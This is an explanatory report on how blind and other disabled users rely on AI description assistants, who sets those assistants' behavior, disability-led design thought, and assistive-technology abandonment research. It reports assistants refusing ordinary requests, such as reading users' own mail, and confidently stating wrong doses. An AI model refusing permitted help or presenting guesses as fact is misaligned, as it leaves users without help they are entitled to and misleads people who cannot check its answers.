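# Involving disabled people in deciding and testing how AI assistants behave

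## What AI assistants do for disabled users, and who sets their behavior

AI assistants now do work for disabled people that used to take another person, or that nobody did at all. They describe photographs and read print aloud for blind and low-vision (BLV) people, caption speech for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and predict words or generate a voice for some people whose disability affects their speech. Users often lack the sense they would need to check the result, so it matters a good deal who decides how these assistants should behave and who tests whether they do. The companies that make the assistants mostly do both, though disabled people take part at some points. Researchers have studied image description for blind users more closely than the other uses, and reading a medicine label is a good example of it.

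### Reading a medicine label

Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, give an example from a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, a US nonprofit. A respondent used an AI tool to read the package for a tube of skin medicine. When the respondent asked specifically for the directions, the answer was to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day."

A blind user photographing a label can't see whether it is in frame, the right way up or obscured by glare. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) recorded a blind man asking ChatGPT to read a label over live video. ChatGPT asked him to angle the object to reduce the glare, but he did not know how. It then told him to tilt the object a bit away from the light, which worked, and it read the label.

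The app then passes the picture to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Outsiders cannot inspect this step in commercial apps, so Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, built an app called VisionPal to imitate them and published how it worked. VisionPal sent each photo to OpenAI's model GPT-4o with a written instruction to reply in one sentence that would be useful to a blind or low-vision person and to leave out anything that person would find obvious. The model's text came back to the phone, where a screen reader (software that conveys the interface in speech or braille) can read it out.

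A one-sentence description of a tube of cream is unlikely to include the dose, so the user asks a follow-up question. With every question, VisionPal sent the image and the whole conversation to the model again, and the model generated a new answer from these and what it had learned in training. Neither VisionPal nor the model looked the medicine up. In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Hildebrandt (2026) explains that models learn to produce the most likely response, but not to judge whether they have enough information to give one. The model may have included instructions to chew tablets in an answer about a cream because such instructions are common on medicine packaging.

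The respondent caught this mistake because people don't chew creams, and decided to check such information with a person from then on. Mistakes are harder to notice when VisionPal gives the wrong strength of a medicine, as some of its answers did, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Both strengths sound plausible when a phone reads them aloud, so someone has to look at the box to catch the error.

The helper may be a relative or a stranger on a video call. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance*, interviewed a blind woman who had called a volunteer about her thermostat. The volunteer told her it was set to 69, asked what temperature she wanted, and guided her as she turned the dial to 71. Several interviewees found that AI descriptions of a thermostat named the device but left out the temperature.

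### From volunteers to live video

Remote sighted assistance, in which a sighted person elsewhere helps by video or photo, predates the AI tools. In VizWiz, a research system from 2010, a blind person sent a photo with a recorded question and crowd workers sent back an answer. It allowed only one photo and one question at a time, so it worked better for identifying a soup can than for operating a washing machine. Be My Eyes, launched in 2015, connected users to sighted volunteers by live video call. It had 6.3 million volunteers by the time it adopted AI, though The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that a caller could still wait several minutes. Aira offers a similar service with trained, paid interpreters, for around $65 a month according to Chang and colleagues.

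Captioning models removed the wait for an answer, but also most of the conversation. Users of Microsoft's Seeing AI or TapTapSee took a picture and got back a short caption, the name of a product or the text on a page. If the caption left out what they wanted to know, they could not ask for it.

Vision-language models raised the questions again. Be My Eyes added OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, first as "Virtual Volunteer" and then as Be My AI, and Seeing AI adopted similar models. OpenAI also promoted the technology for reading web pages. A screen reader goes through a cluttered page line by line, whereas GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* page, could pick out the important part and read or summarize it.

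On December 12, 2024, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that answers spoken questions about live video from the phone's camera. Google worked with Aira on its own prototype. Aira's *Project Astra* page describes early access for selected testers "with visual interpreters supervising for safety," and the Braille Monitor (2025), the magazine of the National Federation of the Blind, reported that the human interpreter would be present but silent. The trial excluded outdoor navigation and tasks on the web.

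On October 1, 2026, Google began releasing Guided Vision, a feature of its Gemini Live assistant for Android phones that describes what is in view and answers questions about it. Its main advance over a still photo is that it helps users aim the camera, giving spoken cues to pan right, tilt down or step back if the camera misses the object. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, lists tiny labels, appliance controls and dropped earbuds among its uses, and reports Google's statement that more than 1,000 of Aira's testers took part in developing it. Guided Vision can make mistakes, and users should not rely on it to find their way or avoid obstacles.

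Be My AI, Seeing AI and Aira are still in use alongside it, as is Lookout, an older Google app that identifies objects and helps with tasks such as sorting mail. Envision, another maker of description apps, is working with Google and the chip designer Arm to run scene description on the phone itself, which would let it work offline. Apple offers VoiceOver Live Recognition on the iPhone and its Vision Pro headset, and InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026) compares it with Guided Vision.

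Computer-use agents go further than these tools by clicking and typing for the user to carry out a task. They could help someone who finds a booking site unusable with a screen reader. But their mistakes can do more than misinform the user, because a wrong click may submit a form before the user notices the error.

### Where an assistant's behavior comes from

If the label is partly in shadow, the assistant might guess, give its best reading with a warning, ask for another photo, or decline to discuss medicines. People choose among these responses well before the user opens the app, through the written specification, the human ratings used in training, the benchmarks used to compare models, and the app's instructions and settings.

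A behavior specification is a written account of how an assistant should act, which a developer uses to train, instruct or judge its model. It can set out what the assistant should decline to do and how it should express doubt. The company and anyone it consults decide what goes in it, and it affects users who haven't read it. The VisionPal researchers added no restrictions of their own, yet GPT-4o sometimes declined to give participants the names and addresses on their own mail. That caution must have come from OpenAI. GPT-4o also declined most of the participants' requests to describe people.

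AI models are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that this method explains some of the false answers they collected. Raters tend to like an answer that seems helpful and to dislike "I am unsure," so the training would favor a plausible guess. They base this on other people's research, and their own study did not measure the effect. They also hold that blind people have had little part in training and evaluating these models. If so, most raters can see, and a sighted rater has to read a medication label closely to notice that an answer gives the wrong dose. The task does not require raters to consider how useful a fluent answer is to someone who cannot read the label.

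Developers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These reflect the judgment of whoever chose the pictures and wrote the questions. Hildebrandt reports that Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, and his colleagues reviewed the existing tests and repeatedly found that sighted people had taken most of the photos, for ordinary purposes. The subject was clear, the question was short and often in English, and the answer was obvious. A model could score well on such a test without having to read half a label in bad light.

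Søgaard's group started instead from a questionnaire, which they developed with blind and visually impaired people over two rounds of revision. A total of 106 people took part, and the researchers used only the replies from people with a visual impairment to choose the subjects of five tests, such as packaging, braille and assistive devices. The researchers built the tests themselves and included some pictures and videos that did not contain enough information for a reliable answer, so that a model could do well by declining to answer.

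Finally, the app's makers write the instruction that goes to the model with each photo, and a sentence or two can change the model's answers considerably. The VisionPal team wrote its own instruction and tried it with two blind or low-vision people. Google Research describes StreetReaderAI, a prototype for exploring street scenes, which has two such instructions. One stresses navigation and safety for blind pedestrians, and the other asks for the history and architecture a tour guide would mention. Most app makers have to rely on instructions because training their own model would cost too much. They can ask for more or less caution, but they can change little about the model itself.

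Users make their own decisions only through settings, and the choices can be narrow. TalkBack, Android's screen reader, can automatically describe all images, only unlabelled images, or none, according to Google's help page *Use image descriptions in TalkBack*. This setting controls whether an image is described, but not what the description includes. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Be My AI with 11 blind users. That version kept no lasting preferences and did not accept a question with the first photo. Users had to listen to a general description before they could ask about an expiration date, and more than half of the participants considered this a serious limitation.

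### Errors the user cannot see

An assistant can fail to give a correct answer by hallucinating, abstaining or refusing. A hallucination is a statement that the image or source does not support. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, a safety document for the first GPT-4 model with vision, quotes an early tester of Be My AI who said it very confidently described an item that was not on the menu. Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. One of Zamiri Zeraati's participants photographed some snow and asked Be My AI to guess its depth, but it avoided guessing. Refusal means declining because a rule forbids the answer, even though the model could give it. VisionPal read one man a letter with details of his salary but declined to read similar personal details on another man's mail.

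Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues count refusals as abstentions, so their figures combine cases where the user can try a better photo with cases where no photo will help. In their study, the app mostly declined to answer because it classed content as sensitive, and it tended to answer even when text was unreadable, which is nearly the opposite of what someone reading a prescription would want.

The user must then decide how far to believe the answers. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, while calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Misfitting With AI* that people who cannot detect errors may overtrust a tool or give it up altogether. Calibration is hard even for an attentive user, because reliability varies with the task. One VisionPal participant gradually stopped cross-checking after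 a run of accurate answers. That would be sensible if the next question were like the last ones, but the app was much better at describing scenes than at reading text, so a month of good descriptions is little evidence that it will read a dose correctly.

A sighted person can check an AI's answer about a label by looking at the label. Sighted people also ask AI about things they cannot check, such as a contract in a language they do not read. But a blind person using an image describer can directly check almost none of its answers, including those a sighted person could check at once. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as touch, smell, memory, a second app, or whether the answer makes sense. Alharbi and colleagues cite similar work with deaf people, who check the output of sound-recognition software with hearing people they trust.

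Blind users can catch some of an assistant's errors from indirect evidence, but they are more likely to miss errors that sound plausible. A woman in Zamiri Zeraati's study asked about a bag of salad and heard that it had expired in February 2024. She knew it could not be that old. If the answer had been wrong by four days, she would have had no reason to doubt it. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), some participants said they could usually tell from context when an app had misread something. Nine found errors harder to spot, and one of them said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know." A blind user's count of an assistant's mistakes therefore leaves out the ones that sounded right. High ratings for accuracy or trust in studies also mean less until somebody has compared the answers with the pictures.

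Makers of these tools respond partly with warnings. Be My Eyes warns people not to rely on Be My AI for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. The advice is sound, given the errors, but people still need to do these things. VisionPal's participants were similarly advised not to make critical decisions based on the AI's answers alone, and they asked it about their medicines anyway. Chang and colleagues found that ChatGPT asked blind participants to verify things by sight or suggested that they find a sighted person. Finding one can mean waiting for a volunteer, paying for an interpreter, or showing a prescription to a stranger.

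## What disability-led design says about whose judgment counts

Advice to check an AI's answer with a sighted person gives that person the final say. Disabled activists have objected to arrangements like this for about fifty years, and designers and researchers, some of them disabled, later took up the objection. They mostly wrote about wheelchairs, screen readers and white canes, and few considered chatbots. Their argument applies well to disputes about what an AI assistant should be for, but less well to disputes about whether a particular answer is true.

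### From the social model to the disability dongle

In November 1975 the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a British organization of disabled people, met the Disability Alliance, which campaigned on disabled people's incomes. *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1975) gives the Union's position that "it is society which disables physically impaired people." On this view, an impairment is a fact about a person's body, such as being unable to walk, and disability is the exclusion that society adds. This idea became known as the social model of disability. It also changes who counts as an expert, because people who regularly face barriers such as stairs know more about them than doctors, whose expertise is in impairments. UPIAS members later wrote in the Union's *Disability Challenge*, accusing the Alliance of doing little more than serve the interests of its "expert"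 leadership.

Disability activists use the slogan "nothing about us without us" to demand a say in decisions that affect them. James Charlton, an American activist, heard it from disability activists in South Africa and made it the title of a 1998 book. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) read it as a claim to "definitional authority," the authority to say what the problem is. The slogan doesn't specify how much say is enough, so a company that had interviewed two blind people could claim to have honored it.

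Ladner (2015), in *Design for User Empowerment*, sets a stricter standard. He divides design into four steps: analyzing the problem, designing, building a prototype and testing it. User-centered design may involve disabled people only in testing, and participatory design also involves them in the design step. Ladner wants them to take part in all four steps and lead the team, because "they have the biggest stake in the eventual product." The same people need not do every step, since designers should not test their own work. His examples are mostly people with technical training. Robert Weitbrecht, a deaf physicist, invented the modem that let deaf people type to each other over the phone. Nicole Torcolini, who is blind, wrote a program in high school that turned her braille mathematics into print her teachers could read. The benchmark work of Søgaard's group at Copenhagen meets Ladner's standard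 only partly, since the researchers built the tests themselves.

Ability-based design is less concerned with who is on the team. In *Ability-Based Design*, Wobbrock, Kane and colleagues (2011) wanted designers to ask "What can a person do?" instead of what disability the person has. In a later article also titled *Ability-Based Design*, Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues (2018) trace bad design to "ability assumptions," which designers base on their own abilities, on those they imagine other people have, or on an average user who may not exist. The US Air Force once built cockpits for the average pilot. One of its scientists later compared 4,063 pilots with the average on ten body measurements and found that none fell within a fair margin of it on all ten.

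Ability-based design changes the system rather than the user. SUPPLE, one of the projects behind the approach, had people with motor impairments do short pointing and clicking tasks, then generated an interface to suit each of them. They were 26% faster and 73% more accurate with it than with the manufacturers' defaults. The software worked only from each person's performance and had no information about muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy. Its success counts against the view that good design can come only from disabled people's own judgment. Still, somebody decided that the interface should be as quick as possible to use, and a user who tires easily might have chosen a different goal. None of the seven principles that Wobbrock and colleagues list requires disabled people to take part in design. One would let users inspect and override what an adaptive system does, but it is optional.

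Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, a disability studies scholar, offers a reason to expect disabled people to know things that others don't. She calls a mismatch between a body and its surroundings "misfitting", and holds that people gain expertise from having to work around it. Alharbi and colleagues apply the idea to image description. Developers built computer vision mostly for sighted people and from sighted people's data, so blind users misfit. Blind users whose languages or household objects the developers neglected misfit in a second way.

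In *Crip Technoscience Manifesto*, Hamraie and Fritsch (2019) use "crip technoscience" to mean the technology that disabled people make, repair and alter for themselves, often as protest. "Crip" is a reclaimed insult. They object to an organization called Tikkun Olam Makers, which described disabled people as "need knowers" and non-disabled engineers as "solution experts." This division limits disabled people to stating the problem, even though it sounds respectful. Among their counterexamples is an encounter in Nicaragua, where Ralf Hotchkiss, a disabled engineer, met four young men who shared one wheelchair. It had broken in 20 places, and they had welded it back together much stronger than before.

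Liz Jackson coined the term "disability dongle" for what designers produce when they overlook disabled people. *A Community Response to a #DisabilityDongle* (Jackson, 2019) describes it as a "well intended elegant, yet useless solution to a problem we never knew we had." Jackson's longer essay for CASTAC, *Disability Dongle* (2022), traces repeated attempts to make a vibrating shoe that guides blind people. An engineer in India began work on one in 2011. Students in Texas presented another as new, and one of them demonstrated it in a blindfold. Two more appeared in 2021. Blind people kept using the white cane because it is reliable and fairly cheap.

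### Independence or interdependence

These writers disagree about help from other people. Assistive technology has usually aimed at independence, meaning doing things without help. Branham gives the example of a device that directs a blind person through an airport, replacing a sighted guide. Some travelers would be glad to do without the guide, and others would miss the company. In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (2018), Bennett, Brady and Branham proposed that designers see access as something people produce together and notice how much of that work disabled people do. They offered this view as a complement to independence, without prescribing it.

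Hamraie and Fritsch are less accommodating, and reject independence and productivity as "requirements for existence." But part of the disagreement is over what "independence" means. Yildiz and Gerling (2026), in *Rethinking Interdependence in HCI*, explain that professionals tend to define it as looking after oneself, whereas disabled people define it as control over the decisions in their lives. Ladner shares the disabled people's view, and says that self-determination "does not mean going it alone." By their definition, a blind man who pays an Aira interpreter to go through his mail when it suits him is independent, even though the professionals' definition would make him dependent.

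Interdependence remains a disputed idea, and some disabled people fear that the term blurs the difference between relying on others, as everyone does, and being forced to depend on them. Yildiz and Gerling reviewed 70 papers on accessible technology that use the concept, and found that many neither define it nor engage with its origins in disability activism. A company could use the term just as loosely to describe an assistant that keeps telling its users to ask a sighted relative.

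Jang and colleagues analyzed 90 papers from 2011 to 2025 and found that researchers often wrote "autonomy" when they meant doing things alone. They propose asking "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?", an approach that suits AI assistants rather well. They use the term "relational sovereignty" for the power to choose whether to manage alone or with others, and on what terms. Someone alone with an app that won't read their mail lacks this power, and so does someone whose carer decides when they eat. The concept applies whether a blind user would rather ask a machine or a sister for help.

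### The argument, premise by premise

For all their differences, most of these writers rely on some version of the following argument:

1. Disabled people know their own needs, and the workarounds they already use, better than people without their disability do.
2. Disabled people bear most of the cost when a technology meant for them goes wrong.
3. People without the disability tend to misjudge both the needs and the costs.
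4. Decisions about a technology should rest with the people who know most about its use and stand to lose most from its mistakes.
5. So disabled people should hold authority over the design of technology meant for them.

Disabled people's knowledge of their own needs does not by itself show that they should share in design decisions. A designer could ask blind people what they need, write down the answers and still make every decision. Asking may not be enough, because the designer has little to lose from a mistake compared with blind users, and even a conscientious designer may pick the wrong things out of what people said.

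The claim about knowledge is the safest of the premises. Ladner observes that a typical designer would try to make a computer's voice sound as natural as possible, while many blind users prefer speech so fast that newcomers can hardly follow it. But people can know their needs thoroughly and still not know what is technically possible. When smartphones lost their buttons, many people assumed blind users could never operate them. Slide Rule, a research prototype that read aloud whatever was under the user's finger, showed that they could, and Apple's VoiceOver now works in much the same way. Cases like this suggest Ladner is right to ask for technical expertise as well as self-determination.

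Alharbi and colleagues support the claim that outsiders misjudge by citing a review of research on smart aids for visual access. In 82% of the studies, the researchers had not involved blind people, and they favored different tasks from the ones blind people wanted help with, such as filling in paper forms. This is better evidence than the vibrating shoes, because Jackson picked those out as failures, and a collection of failures can't show how often outsiders fail. Studies in which disabled and non-disabled people judge the same answers test the claim more directly.

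The principle that people's say in a decision should depend on what they know and have at stake is a moral claim, so no comparison of raters will settle it. UPIAS and Charlton would probably want a stronger principle, since they hold that disabled people should control their own lives even if outsiders judged perfectly, just as adults choose their own meals even though a dietitian might choose better. No finding about how well sighted people judge would undermine that position. Under the numbered argument, however, disabled people would have a weaker claim to decide any matter that outsiders turned out to judge well, though they might still have the most to lose.

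### Three questions about one answer

"Design" covers many decisions, and the argument is stronger for some than for others. Suppose a blind woman is expecting visitors. She photographs a box of cookies and asks an AI assistant whether they contain nuts, and it answers that the ingredients list shows none. Judging that answer means deciding whether it was what she wanted, whether it was true, and whether the risk of relying on it was acceptable.

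She is the best judge of whether she got what she wanted. She knows whether a yes or no was enough or she wanted the whole list, and whether a warning at the end helped or wasted her time. If a sighted rater would have liked the answer to mention something about the packaging, that is only the rater's own preference. But she can't tell when an answer leaves out information she doesn't know exists. If the side of the box warns of traces of nuts and the answer omits this, she will be satisfied until somebody tells her about the warning.

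The answer was true only if it matched the box, which she can't read. Some of the 26 blind people whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed relied on touch or a second app, and also tested an app on familiar things, where mistakes would do little harm. Designers would do well to support these skills. But someone still has to read the packaging, because a cookie with traces of nuts may feel and smell like any other, and a second app would be working from the same photo, which doesn't show the side of the box.

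Blind people are still better placed than sighted people to say which photos belong in a test, which mistakes do the most damage, and whether listeners will take "shows none" to mean "contains none." Sighted raters can also be wrong about what is in front of them, so they can't settle every question of accuracy. Some of the errors that Alharbi and colleagues collected concerned cultural artifacts, which a blind owner may well be able to identify when a sighted rater can't.

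How well users can judge whether an assistant is right also depends on their disability and the task. Someone who dictates because they cannot type can read the transcript and spot a wrong word without help. A deaf person following a lecture by its captions, much like the woman with the cookies, cannot easily check what they are told. Jang and colleagues' question of who gets to decide is little help in either case, because whether the captions are accurate or the cookies contain nuts does not depend on who decides.

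If she is going to eat the cookies herself and has no allergy, the risk is hers to take. She may accept a chance of error that the app maker's lawyers would not, and she knows her alternative to the app, which may be waiting for a volunteer or going without. Disabled people also notice risks that others leave out. A sighted safety team might list stairs and traffic but not public embarrassment. In one study that Alharbi and colleagues describe, blind people tolerated low-risk errors when finding their way indoors but not errors that would embarrass them in public, such as a wrong label for a restroom.

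If a visitor has an allergy, the photo and the answer are the same, but a mistake could now harm someone other than the user, and that person is entitled to a say. People who appear in the background of a photo have a similar claim. So do other blind users, though less obviously, because a company that sets one level of caution for everybody is deciding for people who would accept different levels of risk. Alharbi's participants disagreed about whether an app should state how confident it is. Some thought a low rating would let them discard a bad answer quickly, and others thought the extra information would interrupt what they were doing. Each may have been right about their own case, so none of them could settle the question for the others.

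### Who takes part, and on what terms

This kind of disagreement gives a company that has consulted widely an easy excuse to do what it had already planned. Offering a choice is often better. SUPPLE gave people with muscular dystrophy small, closely packed buttons and people with cerebral palsy large, widely spaced ones, so the two groups didn't need to agree. Ladner understands universal design as making options available, and his example is VoiceOver's slider for the speed of speech.

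Sliders have limits because a model has to behave in some way before the user changes any settings, and one set of training ratings affects everyone's answers. Someone has to make these choices, and disagreement among blind people is no reason to leave them to sighted people. Ladner distinguishes organizations of disabled people, such as the National Federation of the Blind, from organizations "for" them, which non-disabled people typically control. An organization that answers to its blind members has a fair claim to speak for them, but a weaker claim to speak for the many blind people who never joined.

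The people who take part are often unusual in other ways too. Ladner says he intends his approach for people with sensory and physical disabilities, because a cognitive disability may limit the technical expertise a person can gain. That is a large exclusion for a theory of who should design assistants, since people with cognitive disabilities also use them. Alharbi and colleagues recruited only in the United States, through the National Federation of the Blind. In *Help and The Social Construction of Access*, Kameswaran, Robinson and colleagues (2024) found that the evidence on interdependence came only from the Global North, and studied how visually impaired people in India find their way around indoors.

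Testers recruited from too narrow a group can miss an error completely. Alharbi and colleagues cite estimates that commercial software reads printed English with 99% accuracy and printed Arabic with less than 75%. A panel of blind English speakers could test the software for a year and rate it excellent without discovering how poorly it reads Arabic.

Studies that recruit only current users also miss people who never took up the technology. For *Minor Resistance*, Hsueh, Van Dusen and colleagues (2025) spent eight months studying a Seattle nonprofit that serves disabled people and their families, most of them immigrants, refugees or people of color on low incomes. Many of the families spoke little or no English, while most communication devices assumed it, so a family might reasonably choose not to use one. Hsueh and colleagues see this as families negotiating with schools, hospitals and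 insurers that hold more power than they do, whereas researchers usually see a poor fit between person and product.

"Blind users want this" is usually too strong a conclusion to draw from two dozen volunteers. To recruit a different group next time, someone has to pay for interpreters, travel and participants' time. Non-disabled people are even less representative, so these limits don't justify handing the decision back to them.

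Consultation can also change nothing. Sherry Arnstein, writing about American city planning in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), ranked participation on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation on the fourth rung and classed it as tokenism, because people who give their views have no assurance that anyone will act on them. Mona Sloane and colleagues made a similar complaint about AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They pointed out that enormous numbers of people already take part in machine learning, by labeling data or just using a product, without having any say in it.

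Jackson's CASTAC essay is even more critical of "designing with" disabled people. The designer picks the participants, decides what to ask them and keeps the insights that seem relevant. One of the shoes from 2021, the €3,200 Austrian Innomake, came from a business that had a partner with a visual impairment, and its publicity stressed disabled people's involvement "in all stages of development." As described, that comes close to what Ladner asks for, but Jackson places the shoe in the same cycle as the earlier ones because the idea came first and the disabled participants were there to validate it.

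Jackson's criticism may be unfair to this company, but it exposes a weakness in judging involvement by counting participants or stages. Asking whether the disabled people involved could have changed the goal or stopped the project would tell us more. Google's figure of more than 1,000 Aira testers for Guided Vision doesn't show whether they had that power, and a legal duty to consult disabled people doesn't necessarily give it to them.

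Taking part is also work. Jackson compares titles such as "user-expert" and "co-designer" with "student-athlete," a term that US college sports adopted in 1964 to keep players outside employment rules such as workers' compensation. In Jackson's experience, the work named after the hyphen goes unpaid. Blind users already spend time checking answers, and a company that asks them to report every mistake is asking for more of their time. Some would like to do this, and Alharbi's participants wanted ways to challenge a wrong result and help correct it, but their willingness doesn't justify leaving the work unpaid.

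One response is to pay people, and Ladner goes further by telling companies to hire disabled designers and developers. He also notes that there are very few qualified blind researchers, so for now the same few will probably get most of the invitations. Being paid also does not give people authority. Companies pay the people who rate their models' answers, but those raters cannot rewrite the instructions they work from.

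## Records of abandoned assistive technology

People who have no say in how a device works can still stop using it. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have counted how often disabled people abandon their devices. They have repeatedly found that people are more likely to give up a device if whoever chose it did not consider their opinion. Nearly all of these records concern wheelchairs, magnifiers, hearing aids and similar devices, and there is still no good figure for how often people abandon AI apps that describe images.

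### The survey behind the 29%

*Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Phillips and Zhao, 1993) surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they had chosen and obtained their devices, how well the devices worked and how much they used them. Respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices, a figure that is often repeated. They abandoned mobility aids more often than other kinds, and abandonment was highest in the first year and after five years of use.

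Abandonment was associated with four factors: poor device performance, changes in the user's needs, easy procurement, and failure to consider the user's opinion when selecting the device. Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018) note in *Assistive Technology Abandonment* that changed needs had the strongest association. Easy procurement may matter because people give less thought to a device they got easily, and lose less by putting it away.

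The finding about users' opinions bears most directly on whether disabled people should be involved, but it is weaker than it sounds. Phillips and Zhao asked people to look back, so their survey shows that neglect of users' opinions and abandonment tended to occur together, not that asking people what they wanted would have kept the devices in use. Someone who has come to hate a wheelchair may remember the fitting as more high-handed than it was. A rushed clinic might also both ignore its patients' opinions and measure the patients badly, and the bad measurements could be why the wheelchairs were abandoned. The finding is also about choosing among finished devices. A patient who picks one of two magnifiers has much less say than Ladner wants disabled people to have in design.

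Smaller surveys have the same weakness and others. Riemer-Reiss and Wacker's 1999 paper, *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, reported telephone interviews with 53 of the 271 students they had tried to recruit through a campus disability center. The students had abandoned 51 devices and had experience of 134. The abandonment rate is 38% if the 134 include the abandoned devices, and 28% if they are only the devices still in use.

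Petrie and colleagues wanted to rely less on users' memories. They built a phone app that sends a few questions seven times a day to people who use wheelchairs, walkers or prostheses, and a second app for reporting problems as they happen. By 2018 they had only piloted the apps, and on some Android phones the power-saving mode delayed or blocked the questions.

A simpler improvement is to question people first and see later who stops using their device. Jiménez-Arberas and Díez (2021), in *Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices and Other Technologies*, asked deaf and hard-of-hearing people in Spain to rate how their devices affected their lives, on a scale from −3 to +3, and contacted those with hearing aids or cochlear implants again a year later. People who later abandoned their hearing aids had averaged −0.40 on self-esteem, compared with 1.75 for those who kept them. They gave these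 ratings before abandoning the aids, so hindsight can't explain the difference. But people who were already not wearing their aids might have given low scores for that reason.

### Magnifiers and filters

Abandonment rates for vision aids vary widely. Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo (2026), in *From abandonment to adoption*, give a range of 17% to 50% for optical aids in research from the 1980s and 1990s. Most later studies found rates near the bottom of that range or below it.

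Gobeille, Malkin and colleagues (2018), in *Utilization and Abandonment of Low Vision Devices Prescribed on a Mobile Clinic*, telephoned 65 legally blind people three months after their appointments. The patients had abandoned 17% of the devices they received, but 29% of the patients had abandoned at least one. Most had been recommended more than one device, so a person could give up one and keep another. Phillips and Zhao also reported a figure of 29%, but the match is a coincidence because theirs was a share of devices.

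LVPEI's *Abandonment of low vision devices* describes an Indian survey with a smaller gap between the share of people who abandoned a device and the share of devices abandoned, because most people received only one device. A year after an eye center prescribed 312 devices to 286 people, 64 people (22%) had abandoned at least one, so they had abandoned at least 21% of the devices.

Abandonment rates depend on how abandonment is defined. VisionAware, an information site on vision loss, summarizes a study of 119 prescribed devices that counted a device as abandoned if the patient had not used it in the previous three months. By that definition, patients had abandoned 19% of the devices. A small telescope that someone takes to the theater twice a year would probably count as abandoned. In *Compliance With the Use of Low-Vision Aids in a Greek Population*, only one of 75 patients said they had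 stopped using their aid after a year, but another 11 used theirs rarely. Counting rare use as abandonment would raise the rate from about 1% to 16%.

Gobeille and colleagues called patients again at one year and found no significant difference in abandonment from three months, although with 65 people they could have missed a modest one. The purpose of the device had a clearer effect. Patients mostly kept devices for reading and more often gave up those for glare or distance.

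Training may also help. In *Low Vision Rehabilitation in Older Adults*, 91.4% of patients were still using their aids after a year. The researchers credited training beforehand and frequent follow-up, but they had no untrained group for comparison. The few patients who stopped using their aids needed different ones because their sight had worsened.

### Where the 78% comes from

The most alarming abandonment rate in this literature is 78%, for hearing aids. Barak Ventura and colleagues call it contemporary and cite the 2005 edition of Marcia Scherer's book *Living in the State of Stuck*. Petrie and colleagues cite the 1996 edition, along with a 1999 conference paper by Martin and McCormack. If these earlier citations are right, the number is at least 27 years old.

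The figure has also lost its context as later papers have repeated it. Petrie and colleagues wrote of rates "up to" 78%, so it is the highest reported result, not a typical one. Neither they nor the later papers explain how many people the figure covers, how long those people had owned their hearing aids, or what counted as abandonment. Without these details, readers can't sensibly compare it with the 17% for magnifiers.

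Jiménez-Arberas and Díez repeat the 78% figure too, but their own follow-up found a much lower rate. After a year, 25 of 127 people (20%) had abandoned their hearing aids, and six of 30 had abandoned their cochlear implants. The rate among new owners is probably higher, because the participants were already using their devices when the study began, which excluded anyone who had given up in the first few weeks. Jiménez-Arberas and Díez also cite a World Health Organization estimate that 77% of Europeans who would benefit from a hearing aid do not use one. That figure is close to 78%, but it includes people who never had a hearing aid, so it is not an abandonment rate.

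The 29% figure has changed in a similar way. Spiliotopoulou, Atwal and McIntyre (2017), in *The use of evidence-based guidance to enable reliable and accurate measurements*, give the commonly reported rate as within 30% one year after delivery. Phillips and Zhao's figure is within 30%, but it is not a one-year rate, because their respondents had owned their devices for very different lengths of time.

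### Stopping for good reasons

Barak Ventura and colleagues define abandonment as not using a device, or replacing it with a qualitatively different type. This definition includes some good outcomes. For example, blind people used to buy talking color detectors to sort their clothes, and later replaced them with phone apps. Petrie and colleagues call this a "good" type of abandonment and exclude it from their study, but a survey that asks only what people no longer use would include it.

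An abandonment rate doesn't show why people stopped using a device, and different reasons call for different responses from a clinic. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* reports interviews with 10 people. Nine had used a standing frame in hospital and none used one after going home, an abandonment rate of 100%. Some had recovered enough to do without it. The frames were also too expensive and bulky for a home, and one person still needed a frame but couldn't get one.

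### AI apps and the choice of window

There is no reliable figure for how often people abandon AI description apps. Barak Ventura and colleagues found very little research on whether blind people keep using digital tools, and they describe their own claims about AI as hypotheses. They suggest, on what they call anecdotal evidence, that people may abandon apps at least as often as hearing aids. The two works they cite for this cover phone apps in general and apps for lifestyle and mental health. Blind people who depend on an app to read their mail have a stronger reason to keep it than most people have to keep a lifestyle app.

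Clinics can't easily track which apps people abandon. They can telephone patients about a magnifier they prescribed, but people generally download apps by themselves. For *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults*, Zhou, Richard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 501 autistic adults in the United States, many of whom used reminder apps, speech recognition or voice assistants. Of these adults, 87% had never had professional help with getting or using assistive technology.

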